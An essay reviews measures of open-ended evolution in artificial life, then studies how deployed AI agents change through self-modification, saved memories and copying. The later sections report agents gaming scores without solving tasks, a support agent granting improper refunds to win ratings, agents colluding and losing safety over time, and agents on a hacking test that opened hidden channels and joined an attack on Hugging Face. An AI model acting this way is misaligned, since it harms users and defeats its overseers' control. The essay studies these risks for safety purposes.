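Persistence can also be a poor sign of usefulness. Maley modeled hosts and parasites that evolve in response to each other. When a parasite spreads, it puts pressure on its hosts to evolve a defense, and that defense soon removes the parasite's advantage. The most successful components may therefore last less time than they would by chance.

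Maley's solution was to look for components that become common while they are still young:

new activity = the number of components with more than *p₀* copies and an activity below *k₀*

A shadow population sets both limits. This version is better for early warning because a component can qualify as soon as it spreads unusually fast, without having to survive for a long time first. It still misses an ability that is useful but rare, such as the first weak use of citrate in *E. coli*.

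### Trivial systems that pass

Maley also tried to pass the original test with unimpressive models. In one, a grid contains hosts, each with a fixed string of 32 bits. Each parasite has its own string and can displace a neighboring parasite if it matches that neighbor's host at least as well. Parasites gradually spread across the grid, and Maley stopped the model when half the grid was full. Diversity and mean activity kept rising, and new activity stayed positive.

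Maley claimed that this met the definition of unbounded activity, but conceded that "no one would be satisfied" with it as an example of open-ended evolution. The hosts had been there from the start, so the parasites created no new ways of living, and nothing they evolved could surprise an observer. Maley concluded that the definition was missing something.

Channon replied that the model had not passed. Its new activity was lower than its shadow's, and Maley had only assumed that the model would eventually overtake the shadow. Channon also objected that Maley had measured the model only while it was filling up. Maley defended this by arguing that life on Earth may still be filling up too, because most of the sunlight reaching the planet goes unused.

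Other definitions are easier to satisfy. Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a measure of complexity, and showed that a trivial system met the definition. Channon considered whether Geb might pass the test for a similarly trivial reason, since its genomes can keep getting longer. He argued that it does not, because under random selection the genomes could still grow, but the real population would have no advantage over its shadow and the counters would fluctuate around zero.

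Even a real pass on a novelty test reveals very little about what a population can do. Channon could explain Geb's circling agents and some of the early rebels, but the later networks were too complicated for him to understand. The statistics showed that new components kept proving useful, but he could not say what the agents used them for. Channon and colleagues summarize work on Stringmol by Stepney and Hickinbotham, who recommend starting with general measures and then designing specific ones for whatever turns up. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites their reason, which is that a truly open-ended system will eventually do things that no measure chosen in advance can capture.

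## Measuring complexity, diversity and lasting change

Measuring evolutionary activity can show that new components keep proving useful, but not whether the organisms carrying them are becoming more complex or whether the population is splitting into types that live in different ways. Program length and the number of variants are easy to measure, but they are misleading indicators of complexity and diversity.

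Program length is a poor measure of complexity because a program can grow by accumulating code that does nothing. Genome length has the same problem. Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) point out in *Evolution of Biological Complexity* that the length of a species' genome bears little relation to the organism's complexity, partly because much DNA has no function. Counting variants is no better, since error-prone copying produces new variants whether or not any of them is useful, and a population of random strings would score as high as any.

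### Physical complexity

Adami and Cerf's *Physical Complexity of Symbolic Sequences* proposes a way to estimate how much of a genome is in use without knowing what any of it does. The method compares many genomes from a well-adapted population. If a site matters, organisms with a harmful change there die out, so the site looks the same across the population, while a site with no function is free to vary.

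The uncertainty at site *i* is its Shannon entropy across the population, and physical complexity is what remains of the genome's length after subtracting the uncertainty at every site:

*H(i)* = −Σ *p* log *p*

*C* = length − Σ *H(i)*

Here *p* is the share of the population that has a particular letter at the site. If the base of the logarithm is the number of letters in the alphabet, each site's uncertainty lies between 0 and 1.

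Suppose a population consists of eight genomes written in the letters A, C, G and T: AGCA, AGCC, AGCG, AGCT, AGTA, AGTC, AGTG and AGTT.

| Site | Letters in the population | Uncertainty | Contribution to complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All A | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | All G | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Half C, half T | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | A quarter each of A, C, G and T | 1 | 0 |

The length is 4 and the uncertainties add up to 1.5, so subtracting gives a physical complexity of 2.5 sites. Ten more sites without a function would add 10 to both the length and the total uncertainty, leaving the complexity at 2.5. For the same reason, random strings have zero physical complexity, although their Kolmogorov complexity is the highest.

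The result applies only to the environment in which the population evolved. Adami and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that causes respiratory illness. Its complexity is a little under a million base pairs in a human nasal passage and close to zero in almost any other environment, because it cannot survive there.

Adding up the uncertainty of each site separately can give the wrong complexity when sites depend on one another. Suppose sites 3 and 4 each took all four letters equally often but always formed a matching pair, as letters on opposite sides of a folded RNA molecule do. The formula would count two units of uncertainty and give a complexity of 2. But anyone who knows one letter of the pair also knows the other, so there is only one unit of uncertainty and the complexity is 3. Adami and Cerf corrected for this in a bacterial RNA molecule with 76 positions by counting each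 pair once, and estimated its complexity at 44 positions. Other kinds of dependence can make the estimate too high or too low. Measuring the uncertainty of whole genomes would solve the problem, but it takes a sample about as large as the number of possible genomes, so it is feasible only for the shortest genomes.

Adami and colleagues tracked physical complexity through an Avida run with 3,600 organisms of 100 instructions each. Complexity rose over the run but overshot after every major improvement. When a successful mutant takes over, its descendants at first share its whole genome, including the parts that do nothing, and those parts look important until mutations have varied them. A population newly founded from one ancestor gets the highest possible score for the same reason. Physical complexity is therefore least reliable just after a takeover, which is when an observer would most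 want to use it.

For one such improvement, the researchers avoided the problem by testing mutants directly. They took a genome from before the change and one from 203 generations later, and checked which substitutions each could tolerate. The later genome had gained about six instructions' worth of information.

They also argue that complexity has to increase in a large asexual population that has adapted to a fixed environment. A mutation that destroys useful information lowers its carrier's fitness and disappears, while one that adds information can spread. The argument fails if the environment changes, because information about the old environment may then be worthless.

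### Longer programs in Tierra

Standish, in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, used a related measure to check whether Tierra's programs became more complex as they grew. Standish asked how many different programs of the same length behave identically, rather than comparing the genomes in a population. A program's complexity is close to its full length if almost any change alters what it does, because few other programs are then equivalent to it. Complexity is low when most of the code is irrelevant, since many other programs then behave the same way.

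Standish defined behavior by what happened when two programs met, and sorted the programs from a run of 6 billion instructions into 26 types. Long programs were at no disadvantage in this run, and lengths grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion instructions of the run, but complexity did not grow. The 80-instruction ancestor scored about 70, the highest of the 26 types, while a program of 397 instructions scored 34.

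A type with 45 instructions, the length of Ray's first parasites, had a complexity score of 37. If it was a parasite, then parasitism, Tierra's best-known new ability, came with a loss of nearly half the ancestor's complexity, and an observer watching only for rising complexity would have missed it.

The full calculation took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines. A much simpler method, counting the sites where every mutation changes behavior, took about three hours and gave similar results, with a largest discrepancy of 58 percent. Standish cautions that the run was not especially long and that a different definition of behavior would give different values.

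### The MODES measures

*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) uses four measures because a single number cannot distinguish a population that keeps producing new solutions from one that keeps returning to old ones. All four are calculated only from lineages that have lasted.

In Dolson and colleagues' persistence filter, the software gives every organism a tag at some moment, and offspring inherit their parent's tag. After *t* generations, the software includes only the original organisms whose tags survive in the calculation and treats the rest as noise. A small *t* removes harmful mutants, which die out quickly. A larger *t* also removes most neutral mutants, which can survive for a long time by luck. In a well-mixed asexual population of *N* organisms without selection, it typically takes about 2*N* generations for all organisms to descend from a single member of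 the original population. Selection shortens this time, and they found that a *t* equal to the population size usually filtered well enough. With 2,000 organisms, nothing new would then enter the results until 2,000 generations after it appeared.

Next, the software disables the instructions in each surviving genome one at a time, as in the EQU experiments. If fitness falls, the site is meaningful. The software discards all other sites, so that two genomes differing only in unused code count as the same component. It then calculates:

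- Change = the number of components that pass the filter now and did not pass it at the previous check
- Novelty = the number that pass now and have never passed before
- Complexity = the largest number of meaningful sites in any component that passes
- Ecology = −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, where *P* is each component's share of those that pass

Suppose components X and Y pass at the first check, X and Z at the second, and Y and Z at the third. At the third check, change is 1 because Y was absent at the second, and novelty is 0 because Y had already passed at the first. If Y has 12 meaningful sites and Z has 15, complexity is 15. If Y and Z are equally common, ecology is 1 bit, and it would fall toward zero if either became dominant.

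The researchers first tried the measures on NK landscapes, a standard mathematical model in which each organism is a string of *N* bits and the value of each bit depends on *K* others. Their basic version had 200 organisms of 20 bits, with *K* set to 3. By the end, change was close to zero and novelty had almost stopped, as expected of a population that had found a good solution and stayed there.

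They then varied the conditions. When organisms lost fitness for resembling one another, change and ecology increased but final novelty did not, which suggests that the population was cycling through forms it had already produced. When the environment switched every 500 generations, change jumped after each switch and soon fell again. Only a higher mutation rate still reliably produced novelty at the end, but frequent mutation also weakened selection, which let new lineages outlast *t* and pass the filter by chance. Complexity fell in the same runs, which would have given an observer reading all four measures together a reason to doubt the novelty.

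In Avida, the researchers compared an environment where organisms could only copy themselves with one that also rewarded logic functions, as in the experiments on EQU. Complexity differed most clearly between the two. Without the logic rewards, it rose quickly, fell and leveled off, probably because organisms that shed code could copy themselves faster, whereas with the rewards it was still rising at the end. Novelty declined slowly, and ecology stayed low in both environments because neither offered separate niches.

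Testing one site at a time misses parts with backups, as it did for EQU, and makes a fragile genome look more complex than a robust one. It also did not distinguish good solutions from mediocre ones in the NK results. Most populations reached the maximum score of 20, but this meant only that some organism had reached a point where changing any single site was harmful.

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, show how large this error can be. They consider a genome of 5 million sites in which every site affects the value of every other. A population that starts from a random genome gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, because any further single change is harmful. Every site then looks essential, and counting all of them gives 10 million bits of information. Yet selection has altered only about one site in 300,000, and the rest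 of the genome is still the random starting sequence. Real genomes are not this interdependent, but the example undermines any measure, including physical complexity, that treats an unchanging site as evidence of something learned.

### Passive and driven trends

Even an accurate measure of complexity can rise without selection favoring complexity. Suppose a thousand lineages start at ten instructions, the fewest that can copy themselves, and each randomly gains or loses an instruction every generation but can never go below ten. Eventually the longest program will be far longer than any at the start, and the average will also have risen, because no program could become shorter than ten instructions. Biologists call this a passive trend, as opposed to a driven trend, in which selection favors the increase. Stephen Jay Gould argued that the growth of complexity in the history of life was passive.

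One common way to test whether selection favors complexity is to track the simplest organisms. If it does, they should disappear and the minimum complexity should rise, whereas in a passive trend the minimum stays at the lower limit. Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, doubted that this test is reliable, because selection could favor more complex organisms without putting the simple ones at a disadvantage. They preferred to switch selection off and observe what happened.

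In the Polyworld system, each agent has a small neural network, encoded in its genes, that controls how it moves, eats, mates and fights. Its developers measured the complexity of the activity in each agent's network. The measure is zero when the neurons act independently, low when they all do the same thing, and highest when they are partly specialized and partly coordinated.

Researchers ran Polyworld ten times normally and recorded the time of every birth and death. They then repeated each run in "lockstep", a form of shadow population in which births and deaths happened at the same times, but the agents that reproduced or died were picked at random. The lockstep agents still had working brains and bodies, so the researchers could measure the same property in both kinds of run.

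For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster in the normal runs than in the random ones. The founding agents could not sustain their numbers without improving, so selection drove complexity up. Then the normal runs leveled off while the random runs kept climbing. The random runs took the lead at around step 7,000 and kept it until the end at step 30,000, with an average of about 0.33 compared with 0.275. In the researchers' explanation, the agents in the normal runs had found a good enough solution, and selection now removed most departures from it.

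In the normal runs, complexity rose to a plateau. An observer without the random runs could not have known that chance alone would have taken it higher. In three of the ten normal runs, complexity rose again after step 20,000, to about the level of the random runs. Yaeger and colleagues attribute this to new or improved behaviors that spread through the population, though they do not identify any. If they are right, the sudden rise was the useful sign of those behaviors, since complexity was no higher than in the random runs.

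Selecting directly for complexity raised it to about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs, but the agents spun in circles.

### Letting a neural network judge novelty

All these measures need genomes, ancestry or a way to rerun the population. ASAL, the method Kumar, Lu and colleagues present in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), needs only images. It uses CLIP, a neural network trained on a very large collection of captioned images, to turn each image into a list of numbers. Images that look alike to people tend to get similar lists.

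ASAL makes a picture of the simulation at regular intervals and compares each one with all the earlier pictures. The novelty of a picture is one minus its similarity to the closest earlier one, and the simulation's score is the average novelty over the run. A simulation that settles down or repeats itself scores low because its new pictures match earlier ones.

The researchers scored all 262,144 members of a family of simple grid worlds. Conway's Game of Life, which has long fascinated people for the variety of its patterns, ranked in the top 5 percent. In another system, CLIP's numbers changed at a rate that leveled off just when the simulation appeared to stop doing anything new. In a related search for varied simulations, the researchers thought CLIP's results looked better than those from comparing pixels. Pixel comparison treats a familiar object that has moved across the screen as a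 large change.

Later work makes the network's judgment look less like a person's. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) added a second, fairly small model that took each simulation as input and proposed what the next one should look like. Over eight rounds from nine starting prompts, average novelty within a simulation rose by 0.009, to about 0.05. Novelty did not measurably increase in a version where the model had to build on all its earlier proposals. Some patterns faded completely, and in one run the model repeated the word "fragment" in its last four proposals.

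In the Picbreeder project, people bred images together by choosing the ones they liked. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the project with leading vision-language models in place of the people, and the output was clearly different from what people had produced. Choosing images differs from scoring their novelty, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's judgments of what is interesting will match a human observer's.

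With ASAL, the observer doesn't have to choose components, but the network's training has already determined which differences count. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions of open-endedness also fix in advance what to look at. ASAL is also limited to what is visible in an image. An image of Tierra's memory would show programs getting shorter, but probably not that the short ones were using their neighbors' copying code.

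### Multi-scale path divergence

In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (June 2026), Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin object that nobody can explain why a neural network gives the score it does. They propose an explicit formula instead.

It first divides a run into short time windows. In each window, it records how every part of the system behaves, such as how each particle moves, and measures how much those behaviors differ between pairs of parts. The window's heterogeneity is the average difference, corrected for sampling noise. If everything moves in the same way, heterogeneity is zero, no matter how fast it moves.

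The formula then measures whether heterogeneity changes over time, and over what timescales. It averages the values over increasingly long blocks and measures how much detail each step removes, relative to the size of the values. Suppose four windows have heterogeneity 0, 0, 4 and 4. Averaging in pairs gives 0 and 4, which loses no detail. Averaging all four gives 2, which differs from each pair average by 2. The squared differences add up to 8 and the squared pair averages add up to 16, so the ratio is 0.5. With equal weights for the two steps, the score is 0.25. (The full formula also adds a small constant to prevent tiny values from producing large scores.) Four windows that each had a heterogeneity of 2 would score zero, because the value never changes.

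Akhtyrchenko and colleagues tested the measure on artificial examples with known answers. Motionless particles, random motion and a single moving cluster all scored zero or close to it. Two groups moving at different but constant velocities did too, despite their high heterogeneity. The score was high when particles switched velocity one after another, and highest when a cluster split into groups. When all the particles switched at once, the score barely rose, because they never differed from one another for long enough to register. The measure could therefore miss a change that reaches a whole population simultaneously.

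They then searched three artificial worlds for settings with high scores. The search beat random settings in 9 of 10 groups in one world and 7 of 7 in another. In the third, they scored every possible rule. These results show that a search can raise the score, but not that high-scoring worlds are interesting.

A better test was whether heterogeneity helps predict what happens next. The researchers saved moments of high and low heterogeneity in one of the worlds and restarted each several times with different random numbers. In all ten runs, outcomes varied more after the high moments. The researchers describe a rise in heterogeneity as a sign that a system is going through some change, though the rise doesn't identify which change. Even this is uncertain, since a few isolated collisions can also cause a rise. In a second world, heterogeneity rose but the system soon returned to its old pattern.

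The researchers also found that high-scoring systems depend more on their early history, which they connect to physical theories of life, but this result was not statistically significant. According to the abstract, the findings extend to all three worlds, but the researchers tested this finding and the one about future outcomes in only two worlds each. There is no direct comparison with ASAL yet, and preliminary runs were inconclusive. The researchers also used a neural network themselves to judge how far apart two outcomes were.

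### The measures compared

| Measure | What it detects | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | Growth in code | The programs | Unused code accumulates |
| Number of variants | Variety of any kind | The programs | Mutation keeps producing useless variants |
| Physical complexity | Sites that selection keeps the same | Many comparable genomes from an adapted population | A takeover is recent, or sites depend on one another |
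| MODES change and novelty | Lasting types that are new since the last check, or new altogether | Complete ancestry and a wait of *t* generations | Lineages last by luck, as at high mutation rates |
| MODES complexity | The most meaningful sites in any lasting type | A way to test altered copies | Parts have backups, or a genome is merely fragile |
| MODES ecology | Several lasting types that coexist | Complete ancestry and a wait of *t* generations | Types that do the same job count as different |
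| Paired run with random selection | Whether selection is driving a trend | A record of births and deaths, and a way to rerun the population | Nobody can rerun the population |
| Neural-network novelty | Appearances unlike any earlier one | Pictures of the run and a trained network | The change is invisible, or the network ignores it |
| Multi-scale path divergence | Periods when parts start or stop behaving differently from one another | A record of how each part behaves over time | Every part changes at once |

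## How AI agents gain abilities after deployment

AI agents gain abilities after deployment when they edit their own programs, save notes and scripts for later jobs, or reuse what other agents have written, and when the people who run them keep some versions and drop others. Few agents copy themselves as digital organisms do. For each of these four routes, an observer can ask what changes, where the system stores the change, and what determines which changes last.

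### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent and its descendants rewrite their own code. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real agent, so Zhang and colleagues tested each new version on coding tasks instead.

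The starting agent was deliberately basic, with a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing or replacing whole files. The model's parameters stayed fixed, and only the code around the model changed.

In each round, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A different model reads the record of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement, which the parent writes into a copy of its own code. The software tests the new version on 10 tasks, and on more if it passes those. Unlike digital organisms, which can die out, any version that can still edit code enters the archive and stays there, however low its score.

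A parent's chance of selection is proportional to its weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Four working children would reduce that to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20 percent of its tasks and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so weak versions are still selected occasionally.

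The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of bug reports from real Python projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
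| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working version is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered more than self-modification. One bad edit made every later improvement harder when there was no archive to draw on. The starting agent could use the archive to produce about 60 percent of the gain on either benchmark without becoming better at editing agents. The remaining 40 percent is the evidence that improved agents are also better at improving agents. On SWE-bench, that evidence comes from a single two-week run. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent and varied little, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the Polyglot result.

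Some of the measured gain came from how the researchers chose the best agent. On Polyglot, they used the same 50 tasks to select it and to measure it. On the whole benchmark, that agent scored 30.7 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent.

The changes were ordinary engineering, such as editing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and asking a model to choose among them. The gains carried over better to another benchmark than to other models. The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. But when the researchers gave the best Polyglot agent either of two other models, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point.

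Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. As with EQU in Avida, the scores alone did not show which lower-scoring versions would lead to better ones. The score was also an imperfect measure of success, since in a separate experiment one descendant raised its score without solving the problem the researchers had set.

All this happened in a laboratory, with a test between versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. An operator who tests such an agent between jobs may never test the version that did the work.

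### When the evaluator evolves too

An agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore chooses parents by the combined success rate of each candidate and all its descendants so far. This rate resembles the potentiation that Ferguson and Ofria measured in Avida by replaying evolution, but it uses descendants that already exist.

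Both systems judge agents against a fixed standard. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve as well. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, in which each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. Tierra's hosts and parasites changed in a similar way.

The search runs in periods called epochs. The same AI evaluator grades the agents throughout an epoch, without being changed. Meanwhile, the system develops alternative evaluators and compares their verdicts with known answers, such as grades from human experts. At the end of the epoch, an alternative replaces the current evaluator only if its verdicts matched those answers better. After a replacement, the software deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores based on different standards would not be comparable.

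On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the resulting coding agent solved 82.1 percent of tasks the search had never used. A similar search with fixed evaluation reached 75.0 percent, and the same model in a standard harness reached 68.8 percent. The coding agent had to pass real tests in addition to the evaluator's reviews, so these results are solid evidence of a gain.

Results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. An agent that wrote scientific papers raised its average acceptance rate from 21.8 to 40.5 percent, but all four reviewers were AI systems, and one was produced by the same search as the agent. An agent that wrote mathematical proofs scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed rival. When Iacob and colleagues left out the grader that their own system had evolved, the agent no longer led, scoring 4.03 to the rival's 4.08.

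A changing evaluator also complicates monitoring, because a new evaluator can score the leading agent differently even if the agent has not changed. To distinguish capability growth from a change in scoring, an observer needs a separate test that stays the same throughout.

### Saved skills and memories

Agents that cannot change their own code can still save summaries of past jobs, working scripts and advice to themselves. Other software later retrieves a few relevant entries and adds them to the model's instructions. Selection therefore happens twice, when the agent saves an entry and when the software retrieves it. *Agent Drift* (2026) calls the effect of shared memory "implicit self-modification" because behavior changes even though nobody has retrained the model or given it permission to edit itself.

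*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-directed change that goes wrong in unintended ways. In one experiment, a customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and saved its experiences, while the researchers tested its safety every ten rounds. The agent's behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that, some time after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

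To test how strongly memory could cause this, the researchers wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a questionable shortcut had paid off. On average, models with these memories acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8 percent of cases, compared with zero percent without them. Telling the models to treat the memories as reference material and decide for themselves reduced the figure only to 51.4 percent.

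Saved tools can be unsafe to reuse even when they work as designed. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and telephone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. In 25 tests where an agent could make a tool for a harmless task and reuse it for a riskier one, eight models behaved unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average.

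Saving can also preserve mistakes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a convoluted workaround for a simple operation, saves it as the standard method and never looks for a better one. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in a model trained to use a coding tool. After the model worked through up to five easy problems that it could solve without the tool, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57 to 17 percent, and its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 45 percent.

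### Greater ability or greater willingness

Harmless experience can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful ones. All seven became less safe. On a test of web agents, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37 to 50 percent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

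Longer instructions can change a model's behavior, so the researchers also replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The rates were then 38 and 17 percent, almost the same as at the start, so the content of the memories caused the effect. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what gets saved, which is mostly how to get things done and seldom a reason to stop. None of the models recovered with further experience, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

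An agent that stops refusing a task may have been able to do it all along, so the change does not necessarily show a new ability. But when Zhao and colleagues read through the cases where an agent had changed from safe to unsafe, they found some real gains. In 18 to 39 percent of these cases in simulated household tasks, depending on the model, saved examples had mainly taught the agent to write its commands in the correct format. Before that, the agent had seemed safe because it was failing at the tasks.

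When an agent completes a task that a frozen copy of itself fails, the comparison shows growth even if the copy was capable of the task but refused. Someone has to read what the copy did to tell refusal from inability.

### Copying other agents' work

When agents can see one another's work, one agent's success can change how the whole population behaves. Other agents may reuse its script, or may only learn that an approach worked. A shared folder or history preserves the script or the knowledge, and methods spread when other agents can see that they worked.

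Han and colleagues had eight agents play a game about collusion. Each agent chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough others chose it too. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by, for example, 1.2, and failure multiplied it by 0.8. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what all the others had done and earned.

The researchers had trained some of the agents not to collude, and at first this worked. When collusion needed four agents to succeed, one type of training reduced the collusion rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent. But when it needed only two or four, collusion increased over the three rounds as agents saw it succeed. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged agents from colluding.

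The experiment was small and used versions of a single model, but it illustrates a general feature of copying by example. The same behavior can die out below a certain number of adopters and take over above it. A long period with few adopters is therefore only mildly reassuring. Agents can also copy from one another through channels their operators never intended, as on OpenAI's message board in July 2026.

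Long exchanges may also weaken safety instructions. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports that agents in closed groups at first refused dangerous instructions but later agreed to them as new conversation crowded out the original rules. The paper attributes this to a general tendency of isolated systems toward disorder, but that is more an analogy than a mechanism, and the crowding out seems enough to explain the change.

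### Operators and users who keep what works

People select agents even when the agents change nothing themselves. A company tries several prompts, models or arrangements of agents and keeps whichever does best, and users give high ratings to answers they like.

Selecting the best-performing version of an agent may also change its behavior in ways nobody measured. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve an agent's workflow for writing code, and kept the best performer after 20 rounds. The agent refused 36.3 percent of requests for harmful code with the starting workflow, but only 5.6 percent with the selected one. Nothing about the selected workflow looked suspicious. The agent made three separate attempts at each task, and a further step chose among them. That step tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was harmful.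 Adding an instruction to consider safety to that step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 percent.

Replacing the model can have similarly unexpected effects. When Zhang and colleagues gave their starting agent the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score hardly changed, from 20.0 to 19.0 percent. The same replacement raised the best evolved agent's score from 50.0 to 59.5 percent. A company that tested the new model in a simple harness could conclude that it made no difference, then install it in agents whose saved tools let it do considerably more.

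### How much faster directed change can be

In Tierra, a better type spread only by leaving more copies. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculated how much difference it makes if individuals can also learn, or search for improvements themselves.

In their model, every individual chooses between two actions, and the environment then determines which of the two allows reproduction. If action A succeeds with probability *p*, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction *p* of its members choose A. Using another fraction *f* costs it some growth in each generation:

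growth regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

Suppose *p* suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage that stays at 0.4 has a regret of 0.081, which means that it grows about 8 percent less per generation than it could. At the start, one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of adaptation:

- In Darwinian evolution, behavior never changes within a lineage, so the better lineage has to outgrow the other.
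- In Lamarckian evolution, named after the naturalist who thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire, the worse lineage also learns. In the example, it closes 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation.
- In agent-directed evolution, the worse lineage first generates one or more variants of itself. Each closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

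Darwinian evolution took an average of 145 generations to eliminate 99 percent of the population's regret. The Lamarckian kind needed only 22. Agent-directed evolution was faster still, averaging 6.2 generations when the lineage generated one variant and 3.9 when it generated ten.

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because a better type has to become common before it affects the population average. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a type that starts out ten times rarer takes about 28 generations longer. An observer who tracks individual types could notice the better type during that time, but learning and search largely remove the delay.

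How the three rank in speed depends on the model's assumptions. If learning closes only 1 percent of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, which is slower than Darwinian evolution. Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in the model because every variant moves in the right direction. Real agents are less reliable, and about half of the new versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run could no longer edit code.

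Lo and Zhao also examined an evaluator with the wrong target. If the evaluator scores 0.55 highest when 0.6 is actually best, the agents approach 0.55 as fast as they would have approached 0.6. Their regret disappears by the evaluator's measure, but their real regret remains. Generating more variants only gets them to 0.55 sooner.

In the model, the population eventually recovers, because the lineage that has behaved correctly from the start outgrows the misled one. But the smaller the evaluator's error, the smaller that lineage's advantage. With a target of 0.55, recovery is about 16 times slower than ordinary Darwinian adaptation in the same example. Recovery also requires that some unmodified individuals survive and that real outcomes determine which individuals reproduce. A company that replaces all its agents with the highest-scoring version meets neither condition.

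### Where artificial life is a poor guide

Digital organisms usually start with almost no abilities beyond copying themselves, so almost anything else they do is new. An AI agent starts with a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text and code, so an ability that seems new may have been possible from the start. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, never changed its model, and all its gains came from using that model better. When an ability is first seen therefore depends heavily on how hard someone looked for it earlier.

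Agents also make changes deliberately. A language model can write the logic function EQU in one line, while Avida's populations had to build it up from simpler functions. A complicated ability can therefore appear all at once, without the partial versions that might have warned an observer. Deliberate changes can still fail, and the runs without an archive suggest that harder problems may still require intermediate steps.

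When an agent saves a useful script, any agent with access can use it a moment later, even if the two have nothing else in common, whereas a digital organism inherits only what its ancestors had. The time a new variant takes to dominate a population of self-copying programs is therefore a poor guide to how fast a script will spread. Lo and Zhao credit Farmer and Belin with foreseeing much of this in 1991, when they argued that artificial organisms would pass on acquired traits directly and innovate by design, and so evolve far faster than living ones.

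Companies start and stop most agents as needed, so the agents do not reproduce, but the scripts, notes and prompts they leave behind do multiply. These are therefore often better to count than the agents themselves. Unlike Tierra's programs, they do not compete for space, so a useless script can sit in a folder for years. Continued use is therefore much better evidence that a script is useful than survival is. Whether a growing collection of saved items amounts to a capability has to be tested separately.

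### Where it still applies

The basic conditions for evolution still hold despite these differences. The customer service agent made an unusual decision (variation), saved it (retention) and repeated it because customers rewarded it (selection). This happened within a single agent, without random mutation or offspring. Ray's program that doubled its share of processor time exploited an allocation rule in much the same way. In both cases, behavior adapted to the rule that determined success, which differed from what the designer wanted.

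Experiments with digital organisms also suggest looking for abilities that enter a population from outside. In some of the soups of random code, self-copying never arose, but a single handwritten replicator could take over. Agents that download tools can likewise bring in outside code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3 percent of the time. When told to check each project for safety first, it still refused only 69 percent of the time.

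## What populations of AI agents have done when left alone

Researchers designed the experiments on AI agents described so far to study change, and they used single agents or small groups. In July 2026, a much larger population formed by accident. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

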